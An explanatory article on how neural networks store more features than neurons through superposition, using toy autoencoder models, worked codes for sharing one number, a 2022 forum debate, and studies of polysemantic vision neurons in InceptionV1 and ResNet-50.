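# How trained neural networks store more features than neurons, and whether one neuron holds several

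## The question: can one neuron stand for both dog heads and car fronts?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between layers, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers between input and output will stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the insides of networks.

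The work would be easiest if each number tracked one recognisable thing. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls this the local view of representation. He contrasts it with the distributed view, put forward by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart in the 1980s, in which every neuron helps encode many concepts. There is evidence for both views in trained networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that clearly detect curves, and others in the same classifier that respond to both cars and dogs. Neurons that track one recognisable thing are rarer in language models. The 2024 forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2.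 Only 5,203 neurons got an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

If a neuron responds to both dog heads and car fronts, the network might represent them in several ways. It might use a single number, positive for dog heads and negative for car fronts. It might instead represent each with a pattern over many neurons, so that telling them apart doesn't depend on any one neuron. Or it might not distinguish them at all.

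### Neurons, features and directions

A layer's outputs form its activation vector. A *neuron* is one coordinate of that vector. Strictly, the term applies only to coordinates that follow a nonlinearity, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Elhage and colleagues explain the restriction by noting that, without a nonlinearity, one could mix the coordinates with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next set of weights. The network would compute the same thing with different coordinates, so it makes little sense to ask what one of them means. A nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the axes special.

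By this standard, the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, although the literature sometimes calls them that. The *residual stream* is the vector passed from layer to layer in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the embedding of the input (the vector that first encodes each word) plus everything the layers have added so far. If the embedding of "bank" were (1, 0), and the first layer added (0, 2) because "river" appeared nearby, the second layer would receive (1, 2).

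A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog head" or "is written in French". Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Barez and colleagues use the word for the structure in the activations, and require that its activity both predict the property and causally affect what the model does. They add that a network may use concepts that people have no name for.

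Theories of how networks store features usually assume that the features are *sparse*, meaning absent from most inputs. Bau's example is the feature "there is a dog's head in the photo", whose value is zero for most photographs and positive for a few.

A *feature direction* is the vector that the network adds to its activations when a feature is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the activation vector as h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, where each f is the value of a feature and each w is that feature's direction. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This additive form is a hypothesis about trained networks, supported by a good deal of evidence. It covers only the step from features to activations; detecting a dog head from pixels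 can take many nonlinear steps.

### Overlapping directions

In a layer with two coordinates and three features, a dog head might add (1, 0), a car front (0, 1) and a traffic light (0.6, 0.8). In a plane, at most two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so the traffic light's direction partly overlaps with the other two.

A later layer, or a researcher, recovers a feature's value from the activations using a *read-out*. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adds up the results. For a photograph of only a traffic light, it correctly gives 1 for the traffic light, but it also gives 0.6 for a dog head and 0.8 for a car front. These false signals are called *interference*.

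If every feature is either fully present or absent, a nonlinear read-out can remove the false readings. When only a traffic light is present, subtracting 0.8 from each reading, setting negative results to zero and multiplying by five gives 1 for the traffic light and 0 for the other two features. The same method works for a dog head alone and for a car front alone. It fails when a dog head and a car front appear together, because the activations are then (1, 1) and the raw reading for the absent traffic light is 1.4. The amount of error depends on how often features occur together, which is why sparsity is so important in the theory.

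This arrangement is *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues use the word for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, and demonstrate it in toy models, small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose themselves. They warn that it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the idea into two conditions:

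- Each feature in the set overlaps with at least one other, so that the inner product of their directions (the sum of the products of matching entries) is not zero.
- A single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance, measured by the share of the feature's variation that the decoder explains.

The three-feature layer meets the overlap condition, and it meets the recovery condition once the features are rare enough. Because a set no larger than the number of dimensions can also meet both conditions, Shi and colleagues count recoverable features per dimension too. A count above one means that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Interference between features is sometimes useful. When Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of words from Wikipedia text, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helped the network reconstruct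 "Christmas", since the two words tend to appear together.

Nobody knows a trained network's directions beforehand, so researchers usually estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder's middle layer is much wider than the layers of the model under study, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, whereas an ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used about 32,000 directions for GPT-2's residual stream of 768 dimensions, some 43 times as many. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so a large dictionary is not evidence that the network stores that many features. The estimates also call for caution because, in experiments cited by Shi and colleagues,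 autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

### Why a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition

A *polysemantic neuron* is one that responds to several unrelated features. For example, some neurons in vision models respond to both poetry and dice. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without holding more features than neurons, and Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show why.

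Two neurons can represent two features, with a dog head at (1, 0) and a car front at (0, 1). If both directions turn by 45 degrees, a dog head adds (0.71, −0.71) and a car front adds (0.71, 0.71).

| Photograph contains | Neuron 1, before | Neuron 2, before | Neuron 1, after | Neuron 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog head | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Car front | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
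| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, so anyone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still perpendicular, since their inner product is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. A linear read-out therefore recovers each feature exactly, even when both are present. Because the directions don't overlap, this is not superposition by the definition above.

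The rotation example uses a negative value, which a ReLU would set to zero. A ReLU neuron can carry the rotated code only if a constant keeps its input above zero. Without that constant, every entry of a direction is zero or positive, so two directions that share a neuron must have a positive inner product. For ReLU neurons that rest at zero, a response to two features is therefore stronger evidence that the features' directions overlap than the rotation example suggests. It still does not show that the layer holds more features than neurons.

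*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes reasons besides superposition that one neuron might respond to several features. A small network can learn to multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)² and (x − y)², taking the difference and dividing by four. Its neurons then respond to both x and y, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has plenty of neurons. Training can also leave two features on one neuron because the random starting weights happened to put them there. A network might also store features in some nonlinear way, or memorise its data in a form that has no meaningful features. The post still predicts that superposition accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe, and it gives no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

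### The 2022 exchange

The question about dog heads and car fronts came up on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI researchers read, shortly before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. A post there proposed rotating a network's activations until each coordinate affected only a few others in the next layer. One reader objected that under superposition there would be too many features for any rotation to give each one its own neuron.

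A sceptical commenter disagreed, arguing that if dog heads and car fronts never appear together in the training data, a network can do perfectly well with one feature that detects either of them. The commenter held that, to such a network, the two are "the same thing". It has not learned to distinguish them, and it would fail on broader data in which they do appear together.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if two features pass through a single number, and a nonlinear read-out reconstructs them almost perfectly whenever they appear separately, then the network can tell them apart. The sceptic did not see how it could, because if the number simply goes up with the amount of dog head or car front in the picture, no later layer can work out from it which of the two was there. The reply was that the number need not go up with both. The two features can have separate ranges of values,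 far enough apart that the read-out can identify the feature from the range the number falls in.

The sceptic accepted this and now argued that such a network would have a concept for which people lack a short description, something like "dog heads or car fronts". The sceptic also asked whether current networks actually work this way. The commenter knew of no work that had identified superposition in exactly this form in a network of practical use, though toy models showed it. The commenter also cited indirect evidence from language models. Anthropic had tried SoLU, an activation function that works against superposition. Performance suffered badly, then recovered when the researchers added a normalisation step that made superposition possible again. The commenter granted that something else might explain the recovery. Even at face value, the result supports superposition in general and leaves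 open whether two features ever share one number.

They also disagreed about how much a network could do with such codes. The sceptic expected general intelligence to need concepts that combine freely. For example, people normally see cars on roads, yet they can plan to drive one on the moon. The other side replied that many features are sparse by nature. A word belongs to one language and usually not to another, and a token (the unit of text that a language model reads) either begins a longer word or does not. Someone also commented in the thread that a separate neuron for each rare feature would be wasteful, because two independent features that are each present in 5% of inputs coincide in only 0.25% of them (the comment misplaced the decimal point and gave 0.025%).

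The argument that features can share a neuron because they exclude each other is sound for languages but weak for dog heads and car fronts, since a photograph can show a dog in front of a car. Such a photograph is a useful test. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, two features that push one number in opposite directions cancel when both are present, and the network loses the combination.

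### Three meanings of "the same thing"

The exact meaning of "telling them apart" matters a great deal in a trained network with thousands of neurons per layer, but hardly at all in the commenters' toy case, because there the layer is one number wide and the read-out is part of the network.

To test whether a single neuron's value distinguishes a dog head from a car front, a researcher records the neuron on many pictures of each and checks whether the values separate. In the rotated example, neuron 1 doesn't distinguish them because its value is 0.71 for both, but neuron 2 does because its sign differs.

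The rotated layer as a whole distinguishes dog heads from car fronts without error, even though neuron 1 is ambiguous on its own. A single ambiguous neuron is therefore poor evidence that a network has confused two things. Whether a layer appears to distinguish them can depend on the read-out. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear read-out may score badly on a feature that a nonlinear one recovers accurately, so a low linear score does not prove that the feature is missing.

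Later layers may not use the difference, even if a researcher can decode it. To test whether they do, Shi and colleagues ask researchers to remove the feature from the activations, or add to it, and see whether the behaviour changes through the pathway that the explanation names. With a sparse autoencoder, this can mean pushing the residual stream along one of the learned directions, which *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes as "clamping" it to a feature. Barez and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of a polysemantic neuron. The neuron must respond strongly to two concepts, and changing its activity on inputs with either concept must affect the behaviour associated with that concept.

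## How two features can fit into one number

Suppose a dog head and a car front each have the value 1 when present in a photograph and 0 when absent. Each appears in a fraction p of photographs, independently of the other. If a layer has room for only one number, h, a later layer must recover both values from h alone. The error rate depends on how h encodes the two values.

### Opposite signs

The *opposite-sign code* sets h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ is the dog head's value and f₂ is the car front's. A dog head alone gives 1, a car front alone gives −1, and a photograph with neither gives 0. Two ReLUs in the next layer can then separate the two values. ReLU(h) keeps the positive part of h, which is the dog head's value, and ReLU(−h) flips the sign first, which gives the car front's value.

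This read-out is exact unless both features are present. In that case h = 1 − 1 = 0, and both readings are 0, as they would be for a photograph with neither. As Shi and colleagues show, this happens in a fraction p² of photographs and makes each reading wrong by 1, so the total squared error averages 2p². A layer that stored dog heads exactly and always gave 0 for car fronts would have an average squared error of p. At p = 0.05, both features appear in 0.25% of photographs, and the average squared error is 0.005 when the features share a number and 0.05 when the number stores only dog heads.

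That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, because a layer that drops car fronts can reduce its error by always outputting their average value. Its error is then p(1 − p), or 0.0475 when p is 5%. Sharing still gives a much lower error at 5%, but it is now better only when p is below a third, instead of below a half.

The ReLU read-out explains a share R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variation, or about 0.95 at p = 0.05. No linear read-out gets above 0.5, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature and a linear read-out cannot remove it, whereas a ReLU sets all negative values to zero.

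If the features have strengths between 0 and 1, the loss may be only partial. A dog head at 0.8 and a car front at 0.3 give h = 0.5, which the read-out turns into a weaker dog head and no car front.

Sparse autoencoders can also miss one feature of an opposite-sign pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model with two pairs of features whose directions were almost exactly opposite, with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. In one pair, a sparse autoencoder's best match for both features was the same dictionary direction. It was active on every sample of one feature and on none of the other, because the encoder passes only positive values. Ignoring sign, the second feature looked almost perfectly recovered, with a match of 0.9997, but removing the dictionary direction had no effect on it. Anyone who looks for opposite-sign codes with a sparse autoencoder needs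 to check the negative side of each direction too.

### Separate ranges

The commenter in the 2022 thread proposed the *offset code* in reply to the sceptic. In that example, exactly one of two quantities, X and Y, is active at a time. The encoder uses a large constant μ and sets Z = Y − μ when Y is active and Z = X + μ when X is active. The read-out gives Y = Z + μ and X = 0 if Z is negative, and X = Z − μ and Y = 0 if Z is positive.

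The read-out picks the wrong quantity when Z falls on the wrong side of zero. If X and Y follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this happens 2.3% of the time for μ = 2 and 0.13% of the time for μ = 3. The resulting errors are large. With μ = 2, a Y of 2.1 gives Z = 0.1, which the read-out decodes as an X of −1.9 and no Y.

Unlike the opposite-sign code, the offset code can carry quantities that are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. But it has no rule for when both quantities are active. Adding their contributions would cancel the constants and leave X + Y, which is usually close to zero, where the read-out is least reliable.

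This encoding is also hard for a network to produce. Most photographs contain neither a dog head nor a car front, so the number needs a resting value, say 0. When even a faint dog head appears, the number has to jump from 0 to about −μ. A linear encoder can't do this, because it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so a faint feature moves the number only slightly. The commenter conceded that an actual autoencoder would not work this way and that the example only showed how such an encoding was possible.

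Reading the number also takes more work. Suppose a dog head puts h between 1 and 2 and a car front puts it between 4 and 5. The expression ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 3) + ReLU(h − 4) equals 1 throughout the dog range and 0 at rest and throughout the car range. Detecting a dog head this way takes four neurons and another layer to combine them, while detecting a feature with its own direction takes one neuron.

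Elhage and colleagues discuss a related code in an appendix. It packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where Z is a whole number and the brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t = 0.352. The first decimal place gives x rounded down to 0.3, and the remaining digits give y exactly. Unlike the commenter's version, this code works when both features are present.

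A network computes continuous functions, so it can't reproduce the sudden jumps in rounding down exactly, but it can approximate each jump with a steep slope. Even with fairly wide slopes and Z = 3, the code had a lower error than keeping only one of the numbers or storing their average. Elhage and colleagues still doubt that large networks use such codes widely, and the extra computation needed to read them supports that doubt.

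Some trained networks do something similar. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running vector. The networks had to repeat a random sequence of up to nine symbols. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 numbers in the running vector, stored the symbols on top of one another at different scales, somewhat like the digits of a decimal number.

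To test this, Csordás and colleagues changed one stored symbol into another by adding the difference between the two symbols' vectors, scaled for that position. The smallest networks then produced the altered sequence 83% and 87% of the time. Edits that assumed separate directions for each position almost never worked in these networks, but they worked 91% of the time in networks with 512 numbers and every time in those with 1,024. So training can produce a code that depends on magnitude when a network has very little space, and it produced separate directions when there was more. However, the small GRUs distinguished positions by the scale of a whole vector, not by ranges of one neuron's values.

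### The ReLU autoencoder

To find out which code training selects, Elhage and colleagues used a network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. The input x has n features. Each is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden vector h has m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same column to read the feature back. The constant b, called the bias, shifts each reading. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² over all features and inputs. The weight Iᵢ, called the feature's *importance*, is how much an error in that feature counts.

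With two features and one hidden number, W = [1, −1] and b = 0 give the opposite-sign code. Elhage and colleagues considered two alternatives, W = [1, 0] and W = [0, 1], which each store one feature and drop the other. They held the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features appeared. They trained ten networks at each setting and used the results to make a *phase diagram*, a map of which solution occurs at each setting. When the features were common, the network kept the more important one. When they were rare and similar in importance, it stored both with opposite signs. The boundaries between these regions were sharp.

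The arithmetic for on-off features shows where such boundaries come from. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, and the second has importance v relative to the first. Sharing gives an expected loss of (1 + v)p², while dropping the second feature gives vp, so sharing has the lower loss when p is below v/(1 + v). This threshold is one half if the features matter equally, but about 9% if the second matters a tenth as much, because sharing also adds error to the more important feature whenever both are on.

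Without the final ReLU, the same network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU makes negative interference harmless as long as only one feature is present. For example, a car front pushes the dog head's reading down to −1, and the ReLU turns this into 0, which is correct because no dog head is present. Positive interference still causes an error unless a negative bias cancels it, and that bias also lowers the readings of features that are present.

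### When both features push the same way

In a *merged code*, both features push the number in the same direction, so it holds only their sum. The sceptic in the 2022 thread had this case in mind. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found that a merged code can be the best solution even for unrelated features. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, he exactly solved the case of two features and one hidden number, without a bias. When both features were important and appeared often, the best weights were nearly equal, about 1/√2 each. He called this the "confused feature" regime.

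With those weights, both readings equal (f₁ + f₂)/2. If only a dog head is present, the dog-head and car-front readings are both 0.5, so both are wrong. If both features are present, each reading is 1, which is correct. The opposite-sign code is correct when only one feature is present and wrong when both are. For on-off features, the merged code's average error is p(1 − p), which is lower than the opposite-sign code's only when p is above a third. At p = 0.05, the merged code's error is 0.0475, more than nine times that of the opposite-sign code.

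Merging two independent features is better than dropping one here only because the network has no bias. A network with a bias could drop one feature and output its average instead, which gives the same loss as merging, p(1 − p).

Merging has an advantage when features tend to appear together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden numbers on three pairs of features. The two features in a pair always appeared together, but their strengths were unrelated. When each pair appeared in no more than about 5% of inputs, all six features kept their own directions. At 25% and above, the features in each pair shared one direction, which carried their sum. With more hidden numbers, the networks gave features that appeared together perpendicular directions.

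Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions. This is a problem for the sceptic's argument, which assumes that dog heads and car fronts never share a picture. In the toy model, that condition most favours giving them opposite signs, which a later layer can tell apart perfectly. The result depends on the loss, which counts errors in each feature separately. A network whose task treated dog heads and car fronts alike could merge them without increasing its loss.

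Correlations can also change the whole arrangement. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, much as each month's name tends to appear in text near the names of neighbouring months. With fewer than six hidden numbers, the network arranged the features in a circle, so that each one helped reconstruct its neighbours. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead.

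### Triangles, pentagons and shares of a dimension

With more hidden numbers, features can share space in groups larger than two. In one example from Elhage and colleagues, a network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

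Shi and colleagues work through the case of three features in two dimensions, whose directions form a triangle with 120 degrees between them. A dog head with value 1 gives a reading of 1 for itself and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and the ReLU removes the negative readings. If a dog head and a car front appear together, each gets a reading of 0.5, so the network still detects both at half strength, whereas two features in opposite directions would cancel out. If all three features appear with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and no read-out can distinguish this input from an empty one.

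In a pentagon, a feature produces false readings of about 0.31 on its two nearest neighbours and about −0.81 on the other two. The network needs a negative bias to suppress the positive readings, so the pentagon is worthwhile only when features are even rarer.

*Feature dimensionality* measures the fraction of a dimension each feature gets. It is Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)², where Wᵢ is the feature's vector and Ŵᵢ is that vector scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has D = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the dot products between different features are −1/2, so each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

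| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues found features clustering at these fractions in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden numbers. Opposite pairs were the most stable arrangement, and the average stayed near half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity. Several outside researchers reproduced the basic results. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the shapes were partly a peculiarity of this toy model, and the results don't establish whether real models contain them.

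Two later studies give reasons to expect less regular shapes in larger or different networks. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat dimensionality as a limited resource, which they call capacity, that is divided among features. The features' shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Loss is lowest when the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share the rest. The rest is divided so that a little more capacity for any of the features sharing it would reduce the loss by the same amount.

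Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that squares its hidden numbers instead of applying a ReLU. Sharing helped only when the features' kurtosis was above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and is then +1 or −1 with equal chance, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing helped only when such features were present in fewer than a third of inputs. This supports the general link between rarity and sharing. But the features overlapped in one large group instead of forming the small, separate polygons, which suggests that the shapes depend on the activation function.

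Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the ReLU autoencoder with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present in a typical input. When the hidden layer was narrow, the trained network gave some features no direction, although all features were equally common. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction. That width grew roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Both below and above the critical width, the network stored more features than it had dimensions.

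A theory that treats the overlaps as random predicted these results well. The typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/√m in a layer of m numbers, or 0.03 when m is 1,000. In a layer that size, the dog-head feature interferes very slightly with thousands of others, and no single feature cancels it. Guo and colleagues therefore associate opposite pairs and polygons with small layers in which few features are present at once. But their features were independent, so the result does not rule out opposite directions for features that exclude each other.

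### From hidden numbers to neurons

The ReLU autoencoder applies its only ReLU at the output, so its hidden layer has no nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare that layer to word embeddings and the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning. Two features stored in opposite directions at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) work equally well at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). When there is more than one hidden number, the toy model predicts that two features share an axis, but not that the axis lines up with any one coordinate.

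A ReLU neuron that rests at zero can't carry the opposite-sign code, because it would give 0 both for a car front and for an empty photograph. The code works only if the neuron's resting value is positive. If the output is ReLU(1 + f₁ − f₂), an empty photograph gives 1, a dog head gives 2 and a car front gives 0. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and allowed the hidden neurons a bias, training produced positive biases of this kind. Such a neuron would be active on almost every input.

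ReLU neurons that rest at zero can use a *spread code* instead. Suppose a dog head adds (1, 1, 0) to three neurons and a car front adds (1, 0, 1). Neuron 1 has the value 1 for either feature, so on its own it looks like a merged code, but neuron 2 responds only to the dog head and neuron 3 only to the car front. A third feature, such as a traffic light, could add (0, 1, 1). Every neuron would then respond to two features, but half of (neuron 1 + neuron 2 − neuron 3) would still equal the dog head's value exactly, whether or not the photograph also contained a car front or a traffic light.

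The spread code saves space when there are more neurons, because the number of possible patterns grows faster than the number of neurons. Five neurons, for example, form ten different pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five hidden ReLU neurons and no hidden bias on ten features of differing importance. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron the network used held one feature. When they were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, three features had their own neurons and another three shared the remaining two, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). When they were present 4% of the time or less, each of the ten features used a different pair of neurons.

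The pair code makes a different kind of mistake from the opposite-sign code. When two features appear together, it still detects both, but it can also report features that are absent. A simple read-out adds the values of a feature's two neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which is exact when only one feature is present. If a dog head adds (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and a car front adds (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), a photograph with both gives (2, 1, 1, 0, 0). The read-out is then 2 for both the dog head and the car front, but it is also 1 for three absent features, including the one whose pattern is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0).

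These results are less certain than those for the network without hidden ReLUs. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each setting and showed only the one with the lowest loss. A hidden ReLU also doesn't help with this task and only limits how the network can store the features, so they next studied a task that needs one, computing absolute values.

The table lists what a researcher should find under each code in a real neuron that responds to both dog heads and car fronts. The entries for the spread code apply to a ReLU neuron that rests at zero.

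| Code | Signs | Ranges of the neuron's value | Spread over neurons | Both features present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite-sign | One feature raises the value above its resting level and the other lowers it | One range on each side of the resting level; faint features lie close to it | One neuron is enough | The effects cancel, and the value is close to its resting level |
| Offset | Any combination of signs | Two bands with a gap between them; even faint features fall inside their band | One neuron is enough | The value may fall between the bands or in the wrong one, unless the code has a separate band for the combination |
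| Merged | Both features push the same way | The ranges overlap | No other neuron in the layer tells the features apart | The value is higher than for either feature alone at the same strength |
| Spread | Both features raise the value | The ranges may overlap completely | Other neurons in the layer tell the features apart | The shared neuron's value rises and both patterns appear, possibly with false readings of other features |

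## Vision neurons that respond to two unrelated things

Researchers noticed neurons of this kind in image classifiers well before the toy models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists reports from 2016 and 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known examples in *Zoom In*, their neuron-by-neuron study of InceptionV1. One neuron responds to both cats and cars, and a set of connections makes neurons for dogs respond to cars too.

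### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each neuron therefore has a grid of values, called a *channel*, with one value per position. Each value is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, passed through a ReLU, so it can't be negative.

Neuron 4e:55 (unit 55 of the layer mixed4e) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation to test whether it detects something these have in common, such as a pair of round shapes that could be eyes or headlights. The method adjusts an image to raise one neuron's value as far as possible, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the value. For 4e:55, it produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron does not track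 a subtle shared feature.

A neuron can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dog heads facing either left or right. Over three layers, the network detects the two orientations in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then feeds both into these neurons. You can't tell from such a neuron's value which way the dog is facing, but the neuron still has one recognisable subject. The sceptic in the 2022 thread thought of "dog heads or car fronts" as a concept of this sort. But a detector of cats or cars has no obvious use in a classifier, unlike a detector of dog heads in any pose, because ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1, puts cats and cars in different classes.

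The connections of a car-detecting neuron suggest how neurons that respond to two unrelated things, such as cars and dogs, might arise. The car detector is unit 447 of layer mixed4c, and Olah and colleagues traced its input to units 237, 373 and 491 of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity at a position raises the later neuron's value if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues published these grids as pictures, without numbers. According to their analysis, the car detector responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

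Unit 447, a car detector, passes its signal to several neurons in the next layer, mixed4d, rather than to another car detector. These neurons seem mainly to do other things, in particular detect dogs. The published examples are units 241, 277 and 417.

Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it suggested that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already isolated cars in one neuron before mixing them with dogs. If the two had been entangled at every stage, the network might have had no way to separate them. They believe that mixing the features saves neurons for more important tasks, and that a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

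The weights are good evidence that the network mixes dog and car features, although many of the published grids show the product of two successive sets of weights, leaving out the ReLU between them. There is less evidence that later layers can undo the mixing. Olah and colleagues argue that they can because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, but they did not measure how well later layers distinguish a dog from a car.

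### Splitting InceptionV1's neurons with sparse autoencoders

If a polysemantic neuron helps represent several features, a sparse autoencoder trained on many neurons at once should find a separate direction for each feature. Gorton (2024) tried this on the network's first five layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

The clearest case was unit 359 of layer mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three autoencoder directions that gave this neuron the most weight, two responded to one orientation each, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double-curve direction became weaker and the single-curve directions became stronger. This fits the idea that the network has two separate curve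 features. However, the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses, and nothing in the network determines which penalty is right.

Other neurons split into parts that were more alike. Unit 376 of the same layer responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Unit 44 of layer conv2d1, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrasts and more complex striped patterns. Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't estimate how many neurons split this way.

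These features also extend over many neurons. InceptionV1 divides its later layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained an autoencoder on a single branch of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. A later autoencoder, trained on the whole layer, showed that many features cross branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch Gorton first studied.

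Neuron 4e:55 and the car detector are in later layers. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found many features for animals and their parts in those layers. In mixed4d, the layer that mixes cars with dogs, features for animal parts had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight in one branch. Bozoukov was studying the branches and did not try to split 4e:55 or the dog neurons that receive the car signal. These neurons may well split as the double-curve neuron did, but neither study tested this.

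### Digital clocks and cauliflowers in ResNet-50

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for polysemantic channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, another classifier trained on ImageNet.

They first looked for channels that matter to more than one class. For each image, they multiplied a channel's activation by the gradient of the class score (how fast the score changes as the activation rises). They counted a channel as relevant to a class if this product made up more than 3% of the layer's total in more than 75% of the class's training images.

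A channel can be relevant to two classes just because the classes share a feature, as two breeds of dog do. Hesse and colleagues therefore examined the previous layer. For each class, they averaged how much every channel in that layer contributed to the channel under study. They then took the cosine between the two classes' lists of averages, which is 1 if the same earlier channels contribute in the same proportions and close to 0 if different ones do. They called a channel polysemantic if the cosine was below 0.5, a threshold they chose with the help of WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes below the threshold were far apart in WordNet.

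Channel 1660 is relevant to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The cosine between their upstream patterns is 0.47, just below the threshold. This corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees, so the two patterns still have a good deal in common.

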